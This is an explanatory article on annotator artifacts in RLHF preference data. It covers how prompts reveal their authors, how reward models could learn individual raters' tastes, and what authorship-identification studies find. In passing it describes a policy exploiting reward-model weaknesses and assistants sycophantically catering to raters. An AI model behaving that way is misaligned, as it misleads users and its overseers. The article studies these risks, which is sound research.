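# Annotator artifacts: can a model learn who wrote or rated its training examples?

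## How human preference data is made, and what counts as an annotator artifact

An annotator artifact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from the habits of one annotator rather than from the task. Annotators are the people whom companies and universities pay or recruit to write or label the examples that language models learn from. One annotator may type every question in lower case, and another may nearly always pick the shorter of two answers. Such a habit does little harm on its own, but a chatbot's training data may link a person's way of writing to the same person's preferences. The chatbot could then learn to recognize the writer and give the answer that person likes, even when a better one is available. Whether this can happen depends on how people make the data and how developers use it.

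### From comparisons to an assistant

Chat assistants usually go through a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number for how good it is. Finally, they adjust the first model, called the policy, until its responses earn high numbers. Much of the training of current models relies on other signals, such as tasks with checkable answers, and language models now make many of the judgements that people used to make. But Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

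Human preference data is made from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt or conversation, two responses, and a person's choice between them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that asking people to choose is practical because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and because there is no single correct answer to copy for qualities such as tone or politeness.

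To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, A) is the reward model's score for response A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. For each comparison, the training program computes the loss, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), which is large when the reward model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer, which takes the prompt and response together and returns one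 number.

That the score takes the prompt as an input is what makes the whole question of annotator artifacts possible, though the prompt matters in a narrower way than one might expect. Add to every score some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it drops out in the subtraction, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set out. A reward model therefore gains nothing from learning that a certain person's prompts tend to get good responses. What survives is anything in the prompt that changes which response comes out ahead. Suppose the score has the form

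r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + g(x) · f(y),

where q is the quality of response y, f its length, and g a weight on length that varies with the prompt. The difference between two scores is then q(x, A) − q(x, B) + g(x) · ( f(A) − f(B) ). The term c has gone and g is still there. It may vary for a good reason, since a request for a summary calls for brevity. It may also be negative for prompts whose spelling and phrasing belong to somebody who dislikes long answers. The formula treats the two cases alike.

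The Bradley–Terry model also has no term for the person who chose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the model's four assumptions and notes that these often fail in practice. The model uses one function r for everybody, so if two people judge differently, a reward model can reflect the difference only through something in the text.

Training the policy comes next. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they did it for an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They took the prompts out of the comparison data, had the policy write a response to each, and used the reward model's score for the finished response as the reward, minus a small penalty:

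reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and its weight λ was only 0.001. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy receives the same prompt as the reward model, so it can use any cue in the prompt that affects the reward. In this case 137,000 of the prompts came from the comparison data, and a language model given about ten human queries to imitate generated another 369,000, which may also carry over some of the annotators' manner. Bai and colleagues point out that the policy may exploit any weakness in the reward model to increase its reward without producing responses that people judge to be better. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct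 preference optimization, but the comparisons are of the same kind, so any artifacts in them remain.

### Author and rater

The author is the person who writes the prompt. The rater is the person who chooses between the responses.

Suppose a worker called Ines opens a chat window and types "my bread came out flat again, what am i doing wrong??" Two responses appear. One suggests letting the dough rise for another hour somewhere warm, and the other lists seven possible causes under headings. Ines picks the short one and types "ok but how do i know when its done rising". Two more responses appear and she chooses again. She is the author of both prompts and the rater in both comparisons. Her lower case and missing apostrophe are in the prompt, and her preference for short answers is in the label. The prompt for the second comparison is the whole conversation so far, so it includes more of her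 writing and the response she already picked. If a colleague, Dragan, had chosen between the same pairs of responses instead, Ines would still be the author but Dragan would be the rater.

Ines does own-prompt rating, the method Bai and colleagues used to collect their data. Their workers wrote a message, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and continued from the one they chose, making about four comparisons per conversation. In a separate task meant to expose bad behaviour, workers chose the more harmful response. Chat products can also collect own-prompt ratings from their customers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines a "comparison mode" in which users pick between two responses to their own prompts. The argument for it is that users know their own subject better than a hired annotator would.

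### Shared artifacts, one writer's artifacts, and taste

The term "annotation artifacts" comes from work on natural language inference, not preference data. In this task, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build SNLI, a Stanford dataset of roughly 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, a program that has only one of them should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.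 The classifier was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets at about the same time. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and got 69.0% accuracy on SNLI.

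These patterns arise because people doing piecework reuse quick ways of writing each kind of sentence. A worker who needs a false sentence uses "nobody" or writes that someone is sleeping. One who needs a sentence that might be true adds a purpose or a "because", and one who needs a true sentence replaces "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues traced some of this to the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors. They also found that the best of three leading inference models scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong, so much of the model's apparent skill came from these cues. Removing the cues afterwards is difficult because deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that the label is one of the other two.

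Language models leave similar cues when they write such data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers could guess labels from model-written hypotheses alone. This hypothesis-only test has since become a routine check on new datasets. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which concerns Southeast Asian culture, models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

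All of these are shared artifacts. The word "nobody" suggests contradiction no matter who wrote the sentence, so knowing the writer's name adds no information. Preference data has its own shared artifacts. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that reward models often rely on the length of a response or an overly agreeable tone.

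Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, use the term annotator bias for artifacts specific to one annotator's writing. A small group of workers often writes most of a dataset, and if one of them uses a phrase that correlates with a label, a model can learn the correlation. For example, a quiz writer might always make the wrong options longer than the right one. Because this cue may mislead on other writers' questions, a model has to recognize, in effect, who wrote a question to benefit from it. Geva and colleagues found that models could often do this for the most productive writers.

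A rater's taste is independent of their writing, so Ines would favour short answers even if she had never written anything. Such a preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since Bai and colleagues largely let their workers decide what "helpful" meant. Taste affects the labels, but it can be seen only across many choices by the same person.

The annotator artifact that matters for chatbots appears when the same person writes the prompts and rates the answers. If an annotator who types in lower case prefers short answers, short answers will tend to win on lower-case prompts, even though lower case is not a reason to answer briefly. If instead all raters prefer long answers, the reward model will score longer answers higher on every prompt, regardless of who rated what.

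### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a chatbot could learn to please its raters individually runs as follows.

1. Text reveals its author.
2. The author of a prompt is often also the rater of the responses.
3. Raters differ, so knowing who the rater is helps to predict the label.
4. Training makes models use whatever helps to predict the label.

If all four conditions hold, a reward model trained on annotators' ratings of responses to their own prompts will score responses partly by who seems to be asking, and a policy trained against it will learn to tailor its answers to that person.

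An invented example with two raters illustrates the third and fourth premises. Ines and Dragan each rate a thousand pairs, always a short answer against a long one of equal quality. Ines picks the short answer 90% of the time, and Dragan picks the long one 90% of the time. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes the raters, the reward model does best by scoring both answers equally, for an average loss of 0.69. If the prompts reveal the rater, the model can score the short answer 2.2 points higher than the long one on Ines's prompts and 2.2 points lower on Dragan's, which reduces the loss to 0.33. Training favors whatever lowers the loss, which here means using the rater's identity.

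Real raters are surely less opposed than that, and the third premise is weakest on how much they differ. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of choices, where choosing at random would give 50%. That comparison used about 320 samples, which they suspected were unrepresentative, and it did not measure how often workers agreed with each other. Low agreement can also come from carelessness. A difference between people helps a reward model predict their choices only if it recurs from comparison to comparison.

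There is good evidence for the fourth premise from cues shared across raters. The inference models of 2018 relied on such cues, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues because they predicted the chosen response in its training data. A model gains less from a cue that identifies one rater, because the cue helps only on that rater's share of the data. That share isn't always tiny, though. Bai and colleagues found that their roughly 20 most prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each.

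Even if the argument is right, the result is not always bad. If Ines prefers short answers, giving them to her helps her. The problem is preferences that have little to do with what a person needs, such as a liking for flattery or for having one's own opinions confirmed. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant caters to these preferences.

The proposed remedy removes the second premise by having someone other than the prompt's author rate the responses, ideally a rater drawn at random. The prompt would still reveal its author, raters would still differ, and training would still use whatever helps, but the author would have no say in the label. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses among the open questions of data collection. He says John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, inspired the question, and he gives sycophancy as the reason for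 asking it. He also sees an obstacle in conversations of several turns, which have to continue in real time. If Ines may not choose between the two answers about her bread, it is hard to see which one she should reply to.

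## How well a classifier can tell who wrote a text

The argument that a chatbot could learn to please its raters begins with the claim that text reveals its author. Researchers can test this claim by collecting texts with known authors, training a classifier on some of them, and measuring how often it names the right author for the rest. That accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy of guessing, which depends on the number of candidates. The difficulty also depends on whether the true author is always one of the candidates, as in closed-set identification, where the classifier only has to pick the best match. In open-set identification, some texts are by people who aren't candidates, and the classifier has to recognize those texts as well as match the others.

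### Workers who wrote test questions

Geva and colleagues used three datasets with records of which worker wrote each example. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 multiple-choice questions by 132 workers, OpenBookQA has 5,457 by 84 workers, and MultiNLI has 402,517 sentence pairs by 380 workers. The five most productive workers on each dataset wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA, 53% of OpenBookQA and 22% of MultiNLI.

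The classifier was BERT, a language model from Google, trained to read one example and choose among six answers: each of the five workers who wrote the most examples, or "other". Its F1 score for each worker is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples credited to the worker that the worker wrote) and recall (the share of the worker's examples that the model found). On CommonsenseQA, the five F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the score was 0.8 for the worker who wrote 24% of the questions. On MultiNLI, all five scores were below 0.5.

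A program that ignored the text and credited every example to one worker would have a recall of 1 for that worker and a precision equal to the worker's share s of the data. Its F1 would be 2s / (1 + s), the highest possible without using the text. This gives 0.39 for the OpenBookQA worker, 0.29 for the most productive CommonsenseQA worker and at most 0.18 for anyone in MultiNLI. BERT was therefore far above chance on the two question sets, and even a score a little under 0.5 on MultiNLI would be well above chance.

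Geva and colleagues tested whether knowing the worker helps with the task itself by putting a worker identifier before each example and training BERT on the original task, answering the question or classifying the sentence pair. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, and both gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA, where workers were easiest to recognize, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Worker identity may have been of little use there, or BERT may have already inferred it from the text, making the identifier redundant.

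If a model relies on familiarity with its writers, it should do worse on examples from people it has never seen. Geva and colleagues held out five workers who had each written little, trained BERT on everyone else's examples, and tested it on those of the five. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size, and repeated the test with five different groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five cases, by 12 to 23 points. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, though their direction is not. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from a drop of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 on CommonsenseQA and from a drop of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 on MultiNLI.

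A drop in accuracy on unseen workers' examples could also mean that those workers write harder questions. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on all the examples of one productive worker, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of those examples into the training set while holding its size constant. Such a small change should raise accuracy if the questions were unfamiliar, because the model now has samples of that worker's language, but not if they were hard. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every one of the top five workers, while on MultiNLI it barely moved. Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI was less affected because it is larger and its examples are spread more evenly across workers. The test doesn't show exactly what BERT learned, though, because a worker who kept returning to the same few subjects would produce the same rise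 as one with distinctive phrasing.

### Four people explaining the same sentences

A classifier can't use subject matter to tell writers apart when they all write about the same things. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which the same four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and wrote a short explanation of each judgement. They trained classifiers on the annotations for 250 pairs and tested them on the other 250. Random guessing among the four annotators would be right 25% of the time.

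The starting point was an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding the sentence pair, label and explanation together gave only 42.5% accuracy. Four explanations of one pair mention the same people and events, so their embeddings are similar whoever wrote them.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the subject matter. Call the embedding of the sentence pair E0 and the embedding of the label and explanation E2, each scaled to length 1. Then

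E4 = norm( E2 − (E2 · E0) E0 ).

The dot product E2 · E0 measures how far the explanation's embedding points in the same direction as the sentence pair's. The formula subtracts that much of the pair's direction from the explanation's embedding, and norm scales the result back to length 1. For example, in two dimensions instead of hundreds, the pair might be at (1, 0), one annotator's explanation at (0.8, 0.6) and another's at (0.8, −0.6). The two explanations have a similarity of 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, because both share a large component with the pair. After subtraction and scaling, they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity is −1.

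Chen and colleagues measured how much content the subtraction leaves behind by using linear regression to reconstruct the sentence pair's embedding from each version. The regression recovered about 50% of the variation from the version that contains everything, 18% from the label and explanation alone, and 4.5% from E4. Some content may also survive in forms that a linear method misses.

With the sentence pair's contribution subtracted, a classifier identified the right annotator from a single explanation 57.3% of the time. It did much better when Chen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of several explanations by the same person, because averaging tends to cancel out content specific to each sentence pair and keep the annotator's recurring habits.

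| Explanations averaged | Pair, label and explanation | Label and explanation | Label and explanation, pair subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 83.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% |

By fifty explanations the subtraction no longer adds anything, because averaging has done the same job.

Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew the groups of fifty behind the 96.4% figure from about 230 test explanations per person, so the groups overlap heavily. The figure is good evidence that these four people differ consistently, but little evidence of how well a classifier would distinguish forty. The embeddings also include the annotator's label, which matters more in the paper's second dataset, where four people scored pairs of questions from −5 to 5 for how closely one paraphrases the other. A classifier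 identified the annotator from one of these annotations 87.8% of the time. But one annotator gave low scores 59% of the time and another gave high scores 79% of the time, so the score alone helps identify the person. A reward model can't use the rater's choice this way, because that choice is what it has to predict.

The features that distinguish the four annotators are harder to identify. One writes longer explanations than the others, and another uses "might" and "I" more. A classifier using twenty such measures, including length, punctuation and hedging, identified the annotator of a single explanation 50.2% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues removed from the embeddings everything these measures could linearly predict, a classifier given groups of twenty explanations was still right 98% of the time, the same as before. They conclude that the classifier relies on a mixture of writing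 habits and ways of framing a judgement.

A reward model reads one conversation at a time, so its situation is closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom row. An annotator's conversation usually contains several messages, though, so the closest match should be somewhat below the top row.

### A thousand chatbot users

In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether the short, practical instructions people type to a chatbot identify their authors, as reflective writing such as explanations can. They used a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, described in *WildChat* (2024). Its makers gave people free access to the chatbot in exchange for consent to collect the transcripts. The collection has no account names, only a scrambled version of each internet address, and Patel and colleagues treated each address as one user.

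They kept only the opening message of each conversation, because people tend to pick up a chatbot's phrasing as they talk to it. After dropping messages that were not in English, very short or very long, they ranked users by how much they had written and ended up with 1,034 people and twenty prompts from each. Half of the prompts were under 98 characters, about the length of one sentence. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the users to serve as unknown authors. For each of the other 828 or so users, they trained on sixteen prompts, used two for tuning and tested on two.

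The best system identified the author of a single prompt 64.2% of the time and had the author among its top five guesses 79.3% of the time. It combined a neural embedding with TF-IDF, an older method that counts words and pairs of words and gives less weight to common ones. TF-IDF alone was nearly as accurate, at 63.0%, while the embedding alone reached 52.4%. The combined system's accuracy was hundreds of times the chance level, which was about 0.12% because each round had only about 828 candidates. Patel and colleagues give the chance level as 0.097%, or one in 1,034.

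Accuracy rose with more prompts per person and fell with more candidates. With 100 candidates, counting words gave 55.0% accuracy from five prompts per person and 76.9% from twenty. With all 1,034 candidates, the accuracies were 38.7% and 62.3%, respectively.

These results are all for closed-set identification, and the system did far worse once strangers could appear. Patel and colleagues scored a known user's prompt by its similarity to the average of that user's training prompts, and a stranger's prompt by its highest similarity to any of the 828 users' averages. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects known users as often as it wrongly accepts strangers, was 0.381 for word counts and 0.421 for the combined system. Random guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of strangers' prompts, the word-count method accepted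 16.6% of known users' prompts.

Telling known users from strangers is hard because a stranger's prompt could resemble any of 828 profiles. This may also explain a result that Patel and colleagues call a paradox. Ten simple measures of style, such as word length and the share of punctuation, identified a prompt's author only 24.9% of the time, yet separated known users from strangers more widely than any other method. Patel and colleagues infer that people's styles are distinctive but inconsistent. However, their measure of separation, d′, uses the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores, so it is just as large when strangers score higher. That appears to have happened here, since a known user's prompt outscored a stranger's only about 28% of the time with the style measures, when guessing would give 50%. Ten numbers are few enough that almost any stranger will closely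 match one of the 828 profiles. The evidence that style is distinctive is therefore the 24.9% accuracy, which is still about two hundred times chance, and not d′.

### Strangers and later conversations

Some services pass their customers' prompts to a chatbot company without names or addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied whether the company could still match the text to customers it already knew. They used SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and coding assistants (mostly Anthropic's Claude Code), and a larger, later release of WildChat. They first deleted file paths, web addresses, account names and project names from the coding chats.

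They sorted the conversations by date, treated the latest quarter as anonymous, and gave the imagined company some or all of the earlier ones with identities attached. Their simplest method computes an embedding of each anonymous conversation, finds the closest one in the company's records, and attributes the anonymous conversation to that record's author if the match meets a threshold. They count a known user as identified if the system correctly links at least one of that person's conversations, and a stranger as falsely accepted if it links at least one of the stranger's conversations to anybody.

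At a threshold where the system falsely accepted 10% of strangers, it identified 50% to 75% of the coding users and about 10% of the WildChat users. Random matching identified at most 5% and 1%, respectively. The coding test had only about 30 known users, so a single user changes the identification rate by more than three percentage points. The WildChat test had between 500 and 1,500, depending on which period's records the company holds. Older records gave worse results than recent ones. Adding more records didn't reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse, because it added more people who could be confused with the right one. Longer conversations were easier to match to users by their embeddings.

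Pham and colleagues also tested whether a company with only anonymous conversations, and no names to match them to, could group them by author. This is closer to the situation of a reward model, which never receives a list of who rated what. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, standard clustering methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the coding chats and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Trivial groupings, such as putting every conversation in a group by itself, scored 0.1 to 0.3.

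### Why 64% and 10% can both be right

Both teams worked with WildChat, and one reports a success rate six times the other's. Much of the gap comes from whether the test includes writers the system doesn't know. In Patel and colleagues' closed test, the writer is always one of 828 known users, so a weak resemblance is enough if the other 827 resemble the prompt even less. When the writer may be someone else, the system has to reject weak resemblances or it will accept many unknown writers. On the same users and prompts, Patel and colleagues' word-count method identifies the right user 63.0% of the time in the closed test, but accepts only 16.6% of true matches at a 1% false acceptance rate.

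The studies also count different units, which makes their false acceptance rates hard to compare. Patel and colleagues count prompts, and Pham and colleagues count people. Suppose a stranger has five conversations in the test period and errors occur independently in each. To keep 90% of such strangers out entirely, the system can wrongly accept only about 2% of their conversations, so a 10% rate per person is much stricter than it looks. But counting people also raises the success rate, because one correct link out of several is enough.

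Repeated text matters in this collection because a classifier can recognize someone who pastes the same paragraph every day with one word changed, without learning anything about how that person writes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one prompt template appears in 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) notes that a small number of users contribute a large number of similar prompts. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), filtering out repeated seven-word sequences cut the English conversations in the later release from about 1,017,000 to about 248,000. Patel and colleagues describe no such filtering, and they chose the users who had written the most prompts, who are likely to use templates more. Pham and colleagues removed exact copies. When conversations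 from several users shared their first or last fifty characters, the team removed all of them, because inspection showed that most came from automated programs. When the matching conversations came from one user, the team kept the two earliest.

Users are also easier to identify from prompts written close together in time, because people come back to one essay or spreadsheet for a week and then drop it. Patel and colleagues don't describe splitting their prompts by date, so one prompt about an essay could be in the training set and another in the test set. Pham and colleagues tested only on conversations later than anything in the records, and the further back the records ended, the fewer users they identified.

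*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzes the later WildChat release, warns that internet addresses identify people far less reliably than account logins, since several people may share an address and one person may have many. Patel and colleagues argue that their figures are a lower bound because such errors make identification harder. But unfiltered templates raise accuracy, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Nor has anyone varied the strangers, the duplicates and the dates one at a time on the same prompts, so we can't tell how many of the missing 54 points each accounts for.

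For training data, the closed test is the better guide. Every comparison in a company's dataset comes from someone the company hired, so there are no unknown writers, and the training program shuffles the examples regardless of date. Prolific annotators, like the 20 or so who produced most of Anthropic's data, also write far more than sixteen prompts each. Since accuracy rises with text per person and falls with the number of candidates, a classifier trained on data like that could well beat 64%. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four experiments used prompts written by paid chat annotators. Templates inflate estimates of how recognizable ordinary writing is, but in training data an opening that an annotator pastes into every conversation does help identify that annotator.

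The open test bears on what happens after release, when everyone who writes to the chatbot is a stranger.

### Style or subject

A classifier may identify an author by how the person writes or only by what the person writes about. For explanations, Chen and colleagues largely ruled out subject matter by giving all four annotators the same sentences. Chatbot prompts lack this control because people choose their own subjects.

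Patel and colleagues found that word counts beat embeddings, which capture meaning, and concluded that habitual word choice is what identifies a person. But word counts reflect subject as well as style, so someone who asks about mortgages every day is easy to find by counting words, whatever their style. Patel and colleagues did swap words for synonyms and saw almost no change, but they replaced only adjectives and adverbs, not nouns. When a model paraphrased the prompts entirely, accuracy fell to 42.9%, a large drop but still hundreds of times chance, as one would expect if the subject helps identify the writer. The results of Pham and colleagues point further toward subject, because rewriting the conversations in a neutral style made almost no difference to how many users the system identified.

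Academics are the clearest case of how well subject alone can identify a writer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. When given five keywords for a paper and asked who works on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time. It did better still with the full text, so it probably gets something from the writing too, although a full paper also contains more information about its subject than an abstract does. Researchers have unusually narrow and public specialisms, and a worker who invents prompts for a living may cover a wider range of subjects.

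Authorship specialists have tried to build systems that respond only to style. A common method trains a model to place texts by one author close together and texts by different authors far apart. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, explains that if the texts by different authors come from unrelated discussions, the model can tell them apart by topic without learning style. Drawing them from the same conversation prevents this. A model trained without this precaution did worse when its test pairs came from one conversation, which showed how much it had relied on topic.

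*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) is more encouraging. It finds that one widely used system of this kind owes its success largely to style. It also cautions that style may not be completely separable from content, and that content is sometimes a legitimate clue to who wrote a text. According to *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021), one reason the two are hard to separate is that people choose different words for the same topic. If Ines always writes "sourdough" and Dragan writes "bread", it is hard to say whether the word reflects the topic or the writer.

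For predicting labels the distinction hardly matters. When several people rate, the best possible prediction for a prompt x is a weighted average over raters k:

P(A preferred, given x) = Σₖ P(rater is k, given x) · P(A preferred, given x and rater k).

The prompt gives information about the rater's identity only through the first factor. It makes no difference to that factor whether the information comes from spelling, vocabulary or subject. Suppose Ines writes most of the baking questions in a dataset, rates the answers herself and prefers short ones. Short answers will then tend to win on baking questions. A reward model can learn this from the word "flour", and correcting Ines's spelling wouldn't make it harder to learn.

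Which people the reward model applies Ines's preference for short answers to depends on the cue it uses. If it uses lower case and missing apostrophes, it applies the preference to strangers who type as she does, whatever they ask about. If it uses the subject, it applies the preference to everyone who asks about baking, including people who write nothing like her. The second case is also harder to spot as an artifact, because it is reasonable to think that people want short answers while baking.

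## When the rater also writes the prompt

Recognizing who wrote a prompt helps a reward model predict the label only if the writer also helped choose that label, as when annotators rate responses to their own prompts. Datasets differ in whether prompt writers help choose the labels, sometimes within a single project.

### How Anthropic's workers made a comparison

In Anthropic's 2022 collection, workers rated responses to their own messages, choosing between two responses each time and continuing the conversation from the one they chose. In the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues let workers make any request that an assistant can meet in text, such as a question, a document to edit or a plan to discuss. In the other task, which they call red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful responses. The two responses came from either the same model or two different ones, and workers marked their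 choice on a scale that also recorded the strength of their preference.

The team left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Each conversation had about four comparisons. By the fourth, the prompt contained four messages written by the worker and three responses the worker had preferred to an alternative.

Collection took place in three rounds. The first produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-team comparisons. In the second, an early reward model chose the best of (usually) sixteen candidate responses before workers saw any, and they added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-team comparisons. The third added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, using assistants that the team retrained roughly weekly. The total was 162,000 comparisons from around 40,000 conversations.

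In the third round, workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork could also rewrite one of the two responses. The team stored the rewritten version as the winner and the original as the loser. The worker's writing is therefore in both the prompt and the winning response, so a reward model could learn to favour answers that sound like the person asking. These comparisons made up less than 10% of the round.

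To check quality, the team also tried having workers review each other's conversations and rate each pair of responses. This worked badly. Authors who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between the two responses was harder, and the models changed so often that the reviewers' task kept changing too. The trial does show that a second person can rate a multi-turn conversation after its author has finished it, and that the two may disagree because the question is hard, even if their tastes are the same.

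### The twenty most productive workers

Anthropic recruited most of its workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The team read only the conversations of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data so far, and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It did not select on whether their choices matched anyone else's. Bai and colleagues chose this method because they conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations with the model also judge its answers better, and because writing was easier to spot-check.

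Later the project had about 30 of these "select" workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, while a larger pool worked less regularly, mostly on red-team tasks. Work within the select group was still unevenly divided. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, while Upwork can pay by the hour. The fifteen or so Mechanical Turk workers usually made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, an average of more than 5% each.

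Choosing workers by their writing could increase or reduce annotator artifacts. The team valued variety and discouraged repetition, so its workers probably pasted fewer templates and stuck less to one subject than the average chatbot user does. But the selection didn't screen out people with unusual tastes, whereas a test of agreement would have removed some of them. Daily contact with the team, including discussions of difficult cases on Slack, may have brought the select group's judgements closer together.

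The select workers also talked to assistants trained partly on their own choices. If one of the weekly versions had learned to recognize a prolific worker, that worker was likely to be among the next people to rate it.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Large groups of people can also rate responses to their own prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer with a slider. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at every turn. Participants averaged about 5 conversations, 18 messages and 46 scored responses each.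 Every score is linked to a pseudonymous participant ID, so researchers can test whether knowing who gave a score helps predict it. However, the scores can show little about preferences for long or short answers, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words.

OpenAI mostly kept prompt writing separate from rating when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, all reflecting one person's taste. Customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website wrote 26,584 of the reward model's training prompts, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. Whether contractors ever ranked responses to their own prompts is unclear.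 If OpenAI had assigned the contractors' prompts at random among 40 people, about one in forty, or some 170, would have gone to the person who wrote them.

Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater each, to save money. Each contractor must therefore have ranked responses to roughly 800 prompts, which makes the labels about as concentrated as Anthropic's. But OpenAI had screened its contractors partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers', and people other than the contractors wrote four-fifths of the prompts.

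In Google's work on the chatbot LaMDA, one group of crowdworkers talked to the model and another group judged its responses. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected 6,400 conversations in which five workers judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and another 8,000 in which three workers judged whether each response was safe. The workers gave yes-or-no judgements of single responses instead of comparing several. Because the model gave only one response per turn, the person talking to it did not have to choose between responses, and the judging could happen later. The roles did mix in a further set of conversations about factual claims, where sometimes the person talking to LaMDA checked and corrected its statements during the conversation, and sometimes a worker did so from the record of an earlier one.

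Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used both arrangements for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. In the preference task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. A language model wrote both the user's and the chatbot's messages, and raters picked among versions of each, so they steered the conversation without writing any of it. In the other task, a participant received a rule, such as one against giving financial advice, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. This is own-prompt rating, with one verdict on the conversation instead of a series of choices.

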